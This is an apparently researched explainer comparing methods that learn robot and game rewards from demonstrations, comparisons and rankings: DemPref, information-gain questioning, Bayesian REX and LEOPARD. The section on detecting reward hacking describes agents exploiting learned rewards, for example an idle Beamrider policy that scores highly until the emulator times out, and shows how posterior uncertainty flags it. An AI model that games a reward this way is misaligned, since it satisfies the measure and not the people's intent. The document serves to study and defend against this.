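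Volume removal gives all three questions the same score. Information gain is zero for the pair of identical options and highest for the last pair, where more than 99 percent of the time the person would pick the option that suits them.

The calculation takes about as much computing as volume removal because both average the predicted answers over the sampled weights. To find the best question quickly, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random pairs in advance, stored their features and checked them all each time.

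The robot plans only one question ahead because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. The 2019 paper claimed that this greedy approach would come close to the best sequence. The 2020 version drops that claim and states that information gain offers no such guarantee when each question depends on earlier answers.

Information gain also relies on the model of the person. The robot estimates how hard a question is from the features and the rationality coefficient, so it can still ask a confusing question if two trajectories differ clearly in their features but look alike to a person.

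### An "About Equal" answer

Some of the experiments let people answer "About Equal". The model then needs a further parameter, δ, for the smallest difference in reward that a person can notice. The probability of choosing the first option becomes:

$$P(\xi_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R(\xi_2) - R(\xi_1)}}$$

The formula for the second option swaps the two rewards, and "About Equal" gets the remaining probability. With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the probability of "About Equal" is 46 percent when the rewards are the same but less than 2 percent when they differ by 5, so this answer is evidence that the rewards are close.

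The extra option also fixes the worst flaw of volume removal, which is that showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest score. With three possible answers, a question scores highest when each answer has a probability of one third, but identical trajectories give probabilities of 27, 27 and 46 percent.

### When to stop asking

Each question takes up a person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking it from the information gain. They choose the question with the highest net value and stop when even that value is negative.

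Suppose the robot has become 95 percent confident that the weights are (0, 1). The question about (0, 5) and (5, 0) is now worth only 0.25 bits, down from 0.94 at the start. Even a question the person would answer without error could provide no more than 0.29 bits. If a question must provide at least 0.3 bits to be worth asking, the robot should stop asking.

The cost can also vary between questions. In one experiment, Bıyık and colleagues favoured questions whose options differed mainly in one feature, since these may be easier to interpret:

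$$c(Q) = \epsilon - (\text{largest feature difference}) + (\text{second-largest difference})$$

A question has a cost of ε − 4 if its options differ by 5 in one feature and 1 in another, and a cost of ε if they differ by 3 in both. ε determines how much information justifies another question. Bıyık and colleagues set it by simulating 100 users. For real users, a designer would have to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time.

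The paper presents this stopping rule as optimal. The proof relies on answers having diminishing returns, so if the best question available now is not worth asking, later questions should not be either. This holds for a list of questions fixed in advance, but the robot chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. A question about whether someone cares more about speed or spills might not be worth asking by itself, yet the answer could show which follow-up would be very informative. The rule could then stop too early.

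### Iterated correction and rankings

The search for questions sometimes produces two trajectories that are both far from what the person wants, such as two clumsy movements that never approach the goal. Choosing between them is difficult and tells the robot little. Palan and colleagues addressed this with *iterated correction*, which keeps one reasonable trajectory in every question:

1. The robot stores the person's demonstration.
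2. It generates new trajectories and shows them together with the stored one.
3. The person ranks all of them.
4. The robot updates the posterior, and the top-ranked trajectory becomes the stored one for the next question.

Only a trajectory that the person ranks higher can replace the stored one, so the stored trajectory tends to improve. If the person has given several demonstrations, the robot keeps them all and uses a random one in each question. The demonstrations are therefore used in the questions as well as to set the prior, and this second use does not depend on the likelihood formula with the missing normaliser.

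A full ranking contains more information than a single choice. Three trajectories have six possible orders, whereas picking a favourite has only three outcomes. Palan and colleagues used the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person first picks the best trajectory, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \succ \cdots \succ \xi_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta_C\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{\beta_C\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_j)}}$$

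Suppose three trajectories have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the coefficient is 1. The person picks the best one first with probability 0.67 and then puts the other two in the right order with probability 0.73, so the correct ranking has probability 0.49.

Longer rankings make it harder to generate questions, because the program has to consider every possible order. There are 6 orders for three trajectories and 120 for five. Even with pairs, several participants in the user study complained about the roughly 45-second wait for each new question.

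### When the person neglects a feature

A demonstration can mislead the robot even if the likelihood is exact. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee. The person keeps the mug away from a laptop but thinks little about how close it comes to people. DemPref's prior treats both distances as deliberate. The robot may then start with a wrong belief about the preferred distance from people and use its early questions to correct it.

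The proposed remedy sorts the features into three groups. A statistical test on the demonstrations separates features that the person controlled well from those they neglected, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then adjusts its prior:

- For well-taught features, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For neglected features, it discards that information and treats all weights as equally likely.
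- For irrelevant features, it assumes weights close to zero.

Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the questions with the highest information gain are about them. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on and assumes that the others do not affect the answer. If the person still takes the laptop into account, the robot will attribute the choice to the wrong feature.

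In simulation, the adjusted prior improved on the standard approach by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few questions. With a longer series of questions, the standard approach has more time to correct its prior.

### The limits of hand-made features

All these methods assume that the designer has chosen suitable features. If no feature measures spilled coffee, the robot can't learn to avoid spills, however many questions the person answers. It will fit the person's choices using the features it has, and may infer that the person prefers slow movement.

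A linear reward is also limited because more of a feature is either always better or always worse. Bıyık's thesis illustrates this with a robot that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. Under a linear reward, the best shot always lands near a corner of the area the robot can reach. The robot therefore asks only about shots near the edge and cannot represent a preference for a target in the middle.

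The thesis overcomes this limit with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar trajectories usually have similar rewards. It can represent a reward that peaks in the middle, but the version in the thesis learns only from comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues noted in 2020 that adding demonstrations to such a model might not be straightforward.

### A posterior for Atari

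*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) applies the Bayesian approach to games observed as pixels. Its method, Bayesian REX, is based on T-REX, which fits a single reward function to ranked demonstrations. Bayesian REX instead samples many reward functions consistent with the ranking.

Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is far too slow for Atari. It calculates the probability of each demonstrated action from the optimal Q-values of all available actions under a candidate reward, so each candidate requires training a new agent, which takes more than ten hours for an Atari game. Bayesian REX avoids this by using only the ranking, with the same pairwise likelihood as T-REX. Each comparison involves only two trajectories, so the method doesn't need optimal Q-values or a normaliser over all possible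 behaviour.

The features come from a neural network instead of a designer. The network learns to summarise each screen in 64 numbers by training on several tasks:

- identifying the action that led from one screen to the next;
- predicting the next screen;
- estimating how far apart in time two screens are;
- reconstructing the screen from the 64 numbers;
- predicting the ranking of the demonstrations, as in T-REX.

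Brown and colleagues then freeze the network and treat the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 features. The program sums each feature over each demonstration once and stores the totals, so with 12 demonstrations, testing a new set of weights takes only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and a few further steps. A laptop generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

Bayesian REX does not assume that demonstrations are nearly optimal, so it learns less from demonstrations that are optimal. Standard Bayesian IRL did much better than Bayesian REX in simple grid worlds with more than five optimal demonstrations and no human ranking. An optimal demonstration shows that one trajectory is at least as good as every alternative, while a ranking of a few trajectories compares only those few. Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were imperfect and ranked.

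Brown and colleagues used the same 12 demonstrations per Atari game as T-REX. They trained one agent on the most probable reward function and another on the average of all samples.

| Game | Best demonstration | Most probable reward | Average reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 1,332 | 5,870 | 5,505 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 393 | 391 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 135 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 606 | 735 | 747 |
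| Space Invaders | 600 | 961 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

Both agents beat the best demonstration in all five games, although the agent trained on the most probable reward did so by only 6 points in Seaquest. In Enduro, the agent trained on the average reward scored more than three times as high as the other agent. The most probable reward can be a poor choice when many different rewards fit the ranking almost as well.

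### Using uncertainty to detect reward hacking

The samples also show how much the plausible reward functions disagree about a policy. Brown and colleagues tested this with a policy that does nothing. In Beamrider, this policy keeps the game going until the emulator times out after almost 100,000 steps, so even a tiny mistaken reward per step adds up to a high total.

The table compares such policies with ordinary, partly trained agents. The 5th percentile is a pessimistic estimate because only 5 percent of the sampled reward functions predict a lower return.

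| Policy | True score | Average predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider, partly trained agent | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beamrider, doing nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, partly trained agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, agent trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |

In Beamrider, the average prediction favours doing nothing, but the pessimistic estimate shows that this is a poor policy. In Breakout, the pessimistic estimate wrongly rates the best agent far below the policy that never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is because no demonstration scored more than 32 points, so the ranking does not show whether breaking the upper bricks is good.

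A low percentile therefore indicates that a policy does things the evidence doesn't cover, but the policy may still be good. Human judgement can settle whether it is. Brown and colleagues added one game by each of the two Breakout policies, ranking the good agent's game above all the demonstrations and the idle policy's game below them. The good agent's 5th percentile then rose to 289, and the idle policy's average prediction fell to −5.

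The samples cover uncertainty only about the 64 weights. The network that produces the features stays fixed, so if it fails to represent something important on the screen, none of the sampled reward functions can account for it, and the differences between them will not reveal the omission.

### Active questions for neural networks

Bayesian REX does not include a method for choosing questions. Choosing them by information gain requires samples from the posterior, which are hard to obtain for all the weights of a neural network, so researchers had mostly used this approach with simple reward models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extended the approach to neural networks by searching for a few directions in which the weights can usefully change.

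Their method first trains the network on a small set of comparisons and records how its weights change. It then finds the few main directions of change and afterwards adjusts the weights only along those. The posterior is a bell-shaped distribution over these adjustments. After each answer, the program updates the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. It can then draw as many reward models from the posterior as it needs to find the next question.

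On simulated control tasks, the method needed no more comparisons than four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and it ran much faster. Like the Gaussian process in Bıyık's thesis, it learns from comparisons without demonstrations.

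## What did the robotics experiments find?

In simulation, one demonstration reduced the number of questions DemPref needed by 10 to 25. Participants in a 15-person study preferred a robot arm trained with one demonstration and 15 questions over one trained with five demonstrations. Whether the demonstration came before or after the questions made only a small difference.

### The simulated tasks

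Palan and colleagues gave a simulated user a fixed set of weights in each of three tasks and measured how closely DemPref recovered them:

- **Driving.** A car travels along a two-dimensional highway. The features are its distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other vehicles.
- **Lunar landing.** A spacecraft has to reach a landing pad. The features are its average distance from the pad, its angle, its velocity and its final distance from the pad.
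- **Reaching.** A simulated Fetch robot arm moves towards a goal, with the three features described earlier: distance from the goal, height above the table and distance from an obstacle.

The simulated user answered questions according to the same choice model that DemPref uses to interpret the answers. Real people follow the model less closely, so the test conditions were favourable.

The measure of success is the average cosine similarity between the true weights and the weight vectors in the robot's posterior:

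$$m = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\frac{w\cdot w_{\text{true}}}{\|w\|\,\|w_{\text{true}}\|}\right]$$

A value of 1 means the learned weights point in exactly the right direction. The value is 0 before any feedback because DemPref initially treats every direction as equally likely.

Learned weights can have a high similarity to the true weights and still leave out something important. For example, a robot arm that ignored height completely, with weights of −0.6, 0 and 0.9 instead of the true −0.6, −0.3 and 0.9, would score 0.96.

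### What one demonstration was worth

The first experiment compared learning with and without demonstrations, using eight runs per condition. The robot chose its questions by volume removal, which favours questions whose possible answers it estimates to be equally likely.

| Task | Questions after one demonstration | Questions needed without one | Questions saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 | 20 |
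| Lunar landing | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Reaching | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Palan and colleagues describe runs of 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extending the curves.

An optimiser produced the demonstrations by searching for the controls that would earn the highest true reward. A person steering a robot from a keyboard would probably give worse demonstrations, so each demonstration might save fewer questions.

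### Why three demonstrations did worse than one on the arm

Three demonstrations worked better than one in lunar landing and, for roughly the first ten questions, in driving. On the arm, three worked worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues argue that this is because good demonstrations are much harder to give on the arm, and several poor ones make the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

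That explanation would make sense for people using a keyboard, but an optimiser produced the demonstrations for the simulated arm, so it works there only if the optimiser also did badly. This is possible, because such a search can stop at a trajectory that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. For another experiment, the researchers generated 100 demonstrations and picked out the best and the worst, so the optimiser's results evidently varied. However, they do not report how good the arm demonstrations were.

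The missing normaliser in DemPref's update could also be responsible. Without it, a demonstration can only raise the weight on a raw distance. For the arm, the correct weights for distance from the goal and for height are both negative, so even a perfect demonstration could move them in the wrong direction, and three would move them three times as far. The lunar lander results count against this explanation, because extra demonstrations helped there even though its distance features also have negative weights. Repeating the test with the exact likelihood would show which explanation is right.

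Palan and colleagues used a single demonstration in their remaining experiments with demonstrations, having found that it helped reliably in all three tasks.

### Gains from rankings and iterated correction

A second experiment tested whether the user should rank all the trajectories in a question or only pick a favourite. It used driving and lunar landing tasks, without demonstrations. Rankings led to faster learning than favourites with both three and five options, and ranking three trajectories worked as well as picking the best of five. This is plausible because three trajectories have six possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits, while a favourite among five carries at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. The simulated user ranks trajectories without effort, so the experiment does not show whether rankings save a person's time.

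The third experiment tested iterated correction, which includes the best trajectory so far in every question. Each run began with either the best or the worst of the 100 generated demonstrations. The table shows how many questions the standard version needed to perform as well as iterated correction did with ten.

| Task | After the worst demonstration | After the best demonstration |
|---|---|---|
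| Driving | Far more than 25 | About 20 |
| Lunar landing | About 20 | About 15 |

The gain was statistically significant in every case except lunar landing with the best demonstration. Palan and colleagues expected the method to help most after a poor demonstration, because volume removal tends to generate trajectories that differ from one another. When the stored trajectory is already good, anything better is likely to resemble it.

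Part of the gain may come from comparing more trajectories at a time. Iterated correction requires a ranking of at least three trajectories, whereas the standard method requires a choice between two. Palan and colleagues do not say whether they gave both versions the same number of options.

### The study with a physical arm

Fifteen people then trained a physical Fetch arm with seven joints. Six had experience in robotics, but none had used the system before. They had to teach the arm to get as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table.

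Each participant used two systems, and the order varied between participants. One was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with five demonstrations. The other was DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions, without iterated correction. The researchers chose these amounts so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated user. Participants gave the demonstrations by steering the gripper with a keyboard.

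Reinforcement learning in simulation then turned each learned reward into a policy. Participants watched the physical robot perform three trajectories from each system, in a layout different from the one used in training. They significantly preferred DemPref when asked which robot did the task better and which system they would choose for a similar task (p = 0.0201 for both). If people had no real preference, a difference at least this large would occur about 2 percent of the time.

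Participants did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although many had struggled to steer the arm. Several complained about the 45-second wait for each question. Fifteen such waits add up to more than 11 of the roughly 30 minutes that training took.

The robot trained by IRL did worse than Palan and colleagues had expected. In many cases it never reached for the goal, because IRL had given too much weight to avoiding the obstacle. This did little harm in the training layout, but it did more in a test layout where the obstacle stood closer to the robot.

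A simple example shows how the same reward can work in one layout and fail in another. Suppose the learned reward is three times the distance from the obstacle minus the distance from the goal, in metres:

| Layout | Behaviour | Distance from goal | Distance from obstacle | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Staying still | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Training | Reaching | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
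| Test | Staying still | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Test | Reaching | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The robot reaches for the goal in training but stays still in the test. If the two distances counted equally, it would reach in both layouts.

Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training layouts would help IRL. The missing normaliser may also have hurt its results. DemPref's first stage, which they describe as a form of Bayesian IRL, uses the update without the normaliser. If the comparison system did too, each of the five demonstrations would have raised the weight on distance from the obstacle, regardless of how the person steered. But this cannot easily explain why IRL performed about as well as DemPref when the user was simulated.

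In the study, adding questions to demonstrations worked better than using demonstrations alone. Nobody trained the arm with questions only, so the study does not show whether the demonstrations helped real users. The evidence that demonstrations help comes from the simulations.

### Which questions people found easier

One participant had trouble understanding the questions. Bıyık and colleagues studied whether information gain would produce better questions than volume removal. Information gain favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can easily give.

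The experiments first simulated 100 users with random weights in each of four tasks: driving, reaching, tossing an object into baskets and controlling a simple mathematical system. In all four, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal did, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. They answered randomly chosen questions wrong only slightly more often than those chosen by information gain, so volume removal was producing unusually difficult questions.

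Then 15 people answered questions about driving and tossing in simulation, and 12 answered questions about the physical Fetch arm. Each participant first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. They then received 30 questions per task in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each question. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and reported whether they could tell the two options apart.

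People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not tell apart, significantly more than information gain did in driving and tossing. In those two tasks, participants also preferred the final behaviour learned from their answers to the information-gain questions (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues did not compare final behaviours on the robot arm because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long.

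The test may have put volume removal at a disadvantage, because that method can do worse when the program searches its whole list of 500,000 pairs for the highest score. But Bıyık and colleagues repeated three of the simulations without the list, and the program still learned faster with information gain.

An "About Equal" option improved learning with both methods. It reduced wrong answers, and in most tasks the "About Equal" answers were also informative. The option still helped when the robot did not have each simulated user's threshold for noticing a difference.

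Bıyık and colleagues cite later research in which easy questions misled people into thinking the robot had not understood what it had learned.

Neither study tested the complete method on people. In one, the 15 participants who trained the arm with DemPref answered volume-removal questions. The other compared question types but did not begin with a demonstration.

### Should demonstrations come first?

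To support collecting demonstrations first, Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that asking questions after the demonstrations provides at least as much information about the weights as asking them before. The theorem assumes that people demonstrate according to the Boltzmann model and that the robot chooses questions by information gain.

The proof divides the total information into two parts:

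$$I(w; D, q) = I(w; D) + I(w; q \mid D)$$

D stands for the demonstrations, q for the answers, and I for the average reduction in uncertainty about the weights. The first part is the same in either order, because the person gives the same demonstrations whatever the robot has asked. The second part depends on the questions, and a robot that has already seen the demonstrations can ask about whatever is still uncertain. According to the proof, the answers it gets must therefore be at least as informative, on average, as those it would get by asking first.

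This is correct for a single question. After the demonstrations, the robot picks the question with the highest information gain, so the question it would have asked beforehand cannot be better on average.

When the robot asks several questions, the proof assumes that it chooses the best sequence of questions. Such a robot could always ask the questions it would have asked without the demonstrations, so it could never do worse with them. DemPref doesn't meet this assumption because it is greedy and plans only one question ahead.

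Suppose that, after a demonstration, the robot can ask two of three questions. Question A would provide 1.00 bit of information, while B and C would provide 0.98 bits each. B and C concern unrelated features, so together they would provide 1.96 bits. A overlaps with both, so asking either one after A adds only 0.78 bits. A greedy robot picks the most informative question first, so it asks A and ends up with 1.78 bits. Without the demonstration, A might have looked less useful, and the robot would have asked B and C. In that case, starting with the demonstration would lose information.

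Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in the same article that choosing questions greedily by information gain has no performance guarantee, but they do not apply this caveat to the theorem. Bıyık repeats the proof in the 2022 thesis and calls the chosen question "(greedily) optimal", but greedy optimality is not enough to support the step for several questions.

The theorem also assumes that a person would give the same demonstration at any point in training. But someone who has watched the robot perform 30 trajectories might give a better demonstration, or focus on something the robot keeps getting wrong, so a later demonstration could be worth more.

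### The experiment on order

Bıyık and colleagues tested the order in simulation, using the same four tasks as in their comparison of question types. They ran three conditions 100 times each, with new random weights every time:

- one demonstration followed by 15 questions;
- the same questions budget, with the demonstration added only afterwards;
- 15 questions and no demonstration.

In the second condition, the researchers calculated the result of adding the demonstration after each question, so they could compare the two orders at every stage. The demonstration was the trajectory with the highest true reward in the program's list.

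Starting with the demonstration gave consistently higher cosine similarity than using it later, but the differences were small, especially on the arm. Leaving the demonstration out had a much larger effect, particularly after only a few questions.

Bıyık and colleagues used only one demonstration because additional ones improved the results of both orders and made the gap between them very small. Starting with demonstrations may therefore have a negligible advantage when several good ones are available. The experiment does not show what happens with a misleading demonstration, which could lead the robot to waste its first questions.

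### From linear rewards to pixels

In its simulated tasks, DemPref had to learn three to six weights, and the designer had already chosen what each one measured. A reward model for Atari has to learn from pixels which parts of the screen matter, so the numbers of questions saved do not apply to Atari. Cosine similarity also has no direct counterpart, because a game's score does not provide correct network weights to compare against.

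*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) removed the need for hand-made features. Its reward model is a small neural network that takes the positions of the robot and nearby objects as input, rather than pixels. For each demonstration, a program generates slightly distorted copies and trains the network to give the original a higher reward. These comparisons resemble the automatic labels in the Atari work, except that the worse example is a variation on the demonstrator's own movement.

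In one experiment, 15 simulated people taught a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, either close to a table or without passing over a laptop. With two demonstrations, two physical corrections and two preferences, the network did about as well as a linear method that was given all the relevant features. It also did better than versions trained on six pieces of feedback of only one or two kinds. This suggests that combining different kinds of feedback can help without a linear reward, at least when the inputs are a few positions.

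Mehta and Losey also tested a version of the Atari method, which did worse. But they gave it two demonstrations and four preferences, whereas Ibarz and colleagues used at least 1,133 comparisons. The result shows that the Atari method is unsuitable for so little feedback, not that it learns poorly in general.

Mehta and Losey collected demonstrations first by default, citing the theorem on order. The theorem does not depend on a linear reward, so in principle the single-question version applies to a neural network too. But it requires an accurate posterior over the network's weights, and the three separately trained networks they used only roughly estimate the uncertainty.

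Exploration is the largest difference between the two settings. DemPref can generate trajectories throughout the robot's range of movement before it has learned anything about the reward, so its queries can cover almost any behaviour from the start. Clips of an Atari agent can only show places the agent has reached. In Montezuma's Revenge, comparisons made before any demonstration would nearly all be ties, so the demonstration has to come first for a reason the theorem does not cover.

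## Is it better to learn from both at once or one after the other?

Neither approach is better in general. In 2025 a joint method called LEOPARD clearly outperformed a two-stage pipeline on four simulated tasks, but in tests on language models, joint training has done better in some and two-stage training in others.

### The case for and against separate stages

Collecting demonstrations first is different from training on them first. DemPref collects a demonstration first, but its posterior keeps all the evidence, so later comparisons can outweigh the demonstration without erasing it. A neural network that trains on demonstrations and then only on comparisons can lose what it learned from the demonstrations as its weights change.

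Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, make two objections to training in stages. The first is that the reward model may forget, or never use, information that appears only in the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations show a robot carrying a full cup upright, and the cup also stays upright in every clip the annotator later compares. The comparisons contain no information about tilting, so nothing in the second stage trains the reward model to keep penalising it.

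The second objection is that a staged method has no obvious way to use other evidence, such as a ranking of the demonstrations or recordings of failed attempts. Failed attempts are no use to a policy that learns by copying.

Brown, Ek and Mullins cite the 2018 Atari method as an example of the staged approach, but this is only partly right, because the policy keeps training on the expert's recordings until the end. The objection to the staged approach applies better to the Atari reward model, which learns from the recordings only through automatic labels.

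The main arguments for learning in stages are that each stage can use a standard algorithm and that nobody has to decide how much weight to give demonstrations relative to comparisons. Imitating first also gives the policy the start it needs in games like Montezuma's Revenge. Forgetting the demonstrations later can help when the demonstrator is weak, as in Enduro.

### Treating all feedback as a choice

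A reward model that learns from both kinds of feedback at once needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. They apply the Boltzmann model, which DemPref uses for demonstrations, to any such set:

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

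Here c* is the person's choice, 𝒞 is the set of options, r is the reward function and β is the rationality coefficient. The function ψ maps each option to a robot trajectory, because only trajectories have rewards.

When a person compares two trajectories, the set contains those two, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. The set can also be implicit. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead. Switching it off corresponds to a trajectory in which the robot stops where it is, and doing nothing corresponds to the trajectory it was about to follow. The robot can infer from the person's choice that stopping was probably better.

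For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. Like DemPref, the method multiplies the likelihoods of separate pieces of feedback, but the person can provide any mixture of feedback types.

Jeon and colleagues used this framework to test which type of feedback a robot should request. Their robot had to learn how much a person valued each of three colours in 25-by-25 grids. In each of ten rounds, it asked for either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever it expected to rule out more reward functions. On average across 50 true rewards, demonstrations were better early on, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments.

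They conclude that this supports the Atari method and DemPref, both of which start with demonstrations. But the experiment concerns the order in which a robot collects feedback. Their robot kept every constraint it had learned, so it could not forget anything between stages. The simulated person also never made a mistake.

The grids also show why the set of options becomes unmanageable. If a robot moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, there are about 32 trillion shortest paths between opposite corners. Jeon and colleagues replaced the full set with a shortlist of the best path for each candidate reward and some noisy variations. In Atari, a 25-step clip with 18 actions available at each step allows about 2 × 10³¹ action sequences, and most of the resulting screens are unknown until somebody plays them. When the reward model is a neural network, there is no simple formula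 for the sum over all these sequences.

### How LEOPARD ranks demonstrations

LEOPARD, the method Brown, Ek and Mullins propose, avoids this sum by using only recorded trajectories. It treats a successful demonstration as better than everything the agent has done, and a failed one as worse. The demonstrator can also rank the demonstrations within each group.

These statements form a *partial ordering*, which says which trajectory is better for some pairs but not necessarily for all. Each comparison by an annotator forms another small ordering of two clips. LEOPARD treats each trajectory in an ordering as the person's choice from a set containing that trajectory and everything ranked below it:

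$$P(<_j \mid \tau_i) = \frac{e^{\beta_j R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta_j R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k <_j \tau_i} e^{\beta_j R(\tau_k)}}$$

R(τ) is the total predicted reward of trajectory τ, and τ_k <_j τ_i means that ordering j ranks τ_k below τ_i. The likelihood of all the feedback is the product of these terms over every trajectory and every ordering. A trajectory with nothing ranked below it contributes a factor of 1, so a comparison between two trajectories contributes a single Bradley–Terry term, as in the 2018 method.

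Suppose there are three trajectories: a failed demonstration, an attempt by the agent and a successful demonstration. The rationality coefficient is 1, and the untrained reward model wrongly gives the agent's attempt the highest reward.

| Reward model | Failure | Agent | Success | Likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.53 |
| After training | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

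Before training, the probability of choosing the success from all three is e / (e + e² + 1) = 0.24. The probability of choosing the agent's attempt over the failure is e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88. Their product is 0.22, and the loss is −ln 0.22 = 1.53. Training reduces the loss by raising the reward of the success and lowering that of the agent's attempt.

Any pair in the wrong order adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss, so if the total is below 0.69, as in the second row, the reward model must put every pair in the right order. With thousands of trajectories, the total may stay above 0.69 even if most pairs are in the right order.

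Some simpler formulas lack this property. For example, one could use the probability that the person's choice is any one of the demonstrations, instead of giving each demonstration its own term. Suppose two successful demonstrations have predicted rewards of 5 and 0, and the agent's attempt has 2. The simpler formula gives a loss of only 0.05, because one high reward is enough to make the loss small. LEOPARD's loss is 2.18, because the second demonstration has a lower predicted reward than the agent's attempt. This matters if the agent has to learn the behaviour in the second demonstration before it can learn the behaviour in the first. Under the simpler formula, taking that first step would lower the agent's reward.

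### Rankings that keep up with the agent

The 2018 automatic labels also rank demonstrations above the agent's play, but they cover only clips from the agent's first attempts. LEOPARD adds the agent's new trajectories to the ordering in every round. It then trains the reward model on all the feedback until the loss roughly stops falling, and trains the agent on the new reward. If the agent finds a way to exploit the reward, the demonstrations count as evidence against that behavior before an annotator has compared any clips of it.

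*Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (2024) had already used a similar idea for stored data. A reward model trained on stored clips of a robot arm pushing a cylinder may be unreliable when a new agent's arm is far from the cylinder. The proposed method generates extra preferences that rank the stored behaviour above the agent's own.

Continual ranking is a drawback when the agent overtakes the demonstrator, because LEOPARD would still rank the demonstrator's trajectories higher. This could hold the agent back for longer than the 2018 labels did in Breakout. A similar problem arose with failed demonstrations in Cliff Walking, a grid task in which an agent must avoid a cliff edge. The untrained agent could easily be as bad as these demonstrations, so Brown, Ek and Mullins dropped the assumption that its attempts were better.

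LEOPARD also does not train its policy to copy the demonstrations. The agent starts with random actions, and the demonstrations influence it only through the reward. A penalty on sudden changes in reward between successive steps makes the reward easier to follow, but the agent still has to explore on its own. The need to explore may be why T-REX failed in Montezuma's Revenge. Brown, Ek and Mullins did not test LEOPARD on a similar game.

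### LEOPARD's results

The tests used four simulated tasks: Cliff Walking, Lunar Lander, the running robot Half Cheetah and the four-legged robot Ant. Each result is an average over 16 runs with different random seeds.

Brown, Ek and Mullins first found how many comparisons alone, or demonstrations alone, LEOPARD needed to perform moderately well. For mixtures, they divided the budget, for instance using half of each number. This makes mixed and single feedback easier to compare, but it sets the amount of feedback at a level that suits LEOPARD.

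The two-stage baseline infers a reward from demonstrations by deep inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), then fine-tunes the reward model on comparisons. The table shows final true rewards, with the best result from four training lengths for the IRL methods.

| Task | LEOPARD, both kinds | IRL, then comparisons | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | IRL, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 5,020 | 1,790 |
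| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | 580 | 849 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −34 | −159 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 3,000 | 1,780 |

With both kinds of feedback, LEOPARD did much better than the two-stage baseline in every task. The baseline did worse than IRL with demonstrations alone, and much worse in three of the four tasks. This would be expected if the second stage of training erased what was learned in the first. But the two-stage version had only half as many demonstrations, so the experiment can't show whether forgetting was the cause.

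The 2018 method never drops its demonstrations, so LEOPARD's advantage over this pipeline does not show that it would beat the Atari method.

For Cliff Walking, Brown, Ek and Mullins excluded runs with extremely low rewards, including two of LEOPARD's 16 runs with both kinds of feedback and seven of the 16 runs of the two-stage method that scored 1. Without the exclusions, the gap would probably have been larger.

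The evidence for mixing types of feedback is weaker than the evidence for LEOPARD itself. Adding comparisons to demonstrations raised the average reward in Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking but lowered it in Lunar Lander and Ant, and the gains were smaller than the uncertainty in the results. Comparisons alone did worse than the mixture in all four tasks, most clearly in Cliff Walking, where they scored −252.

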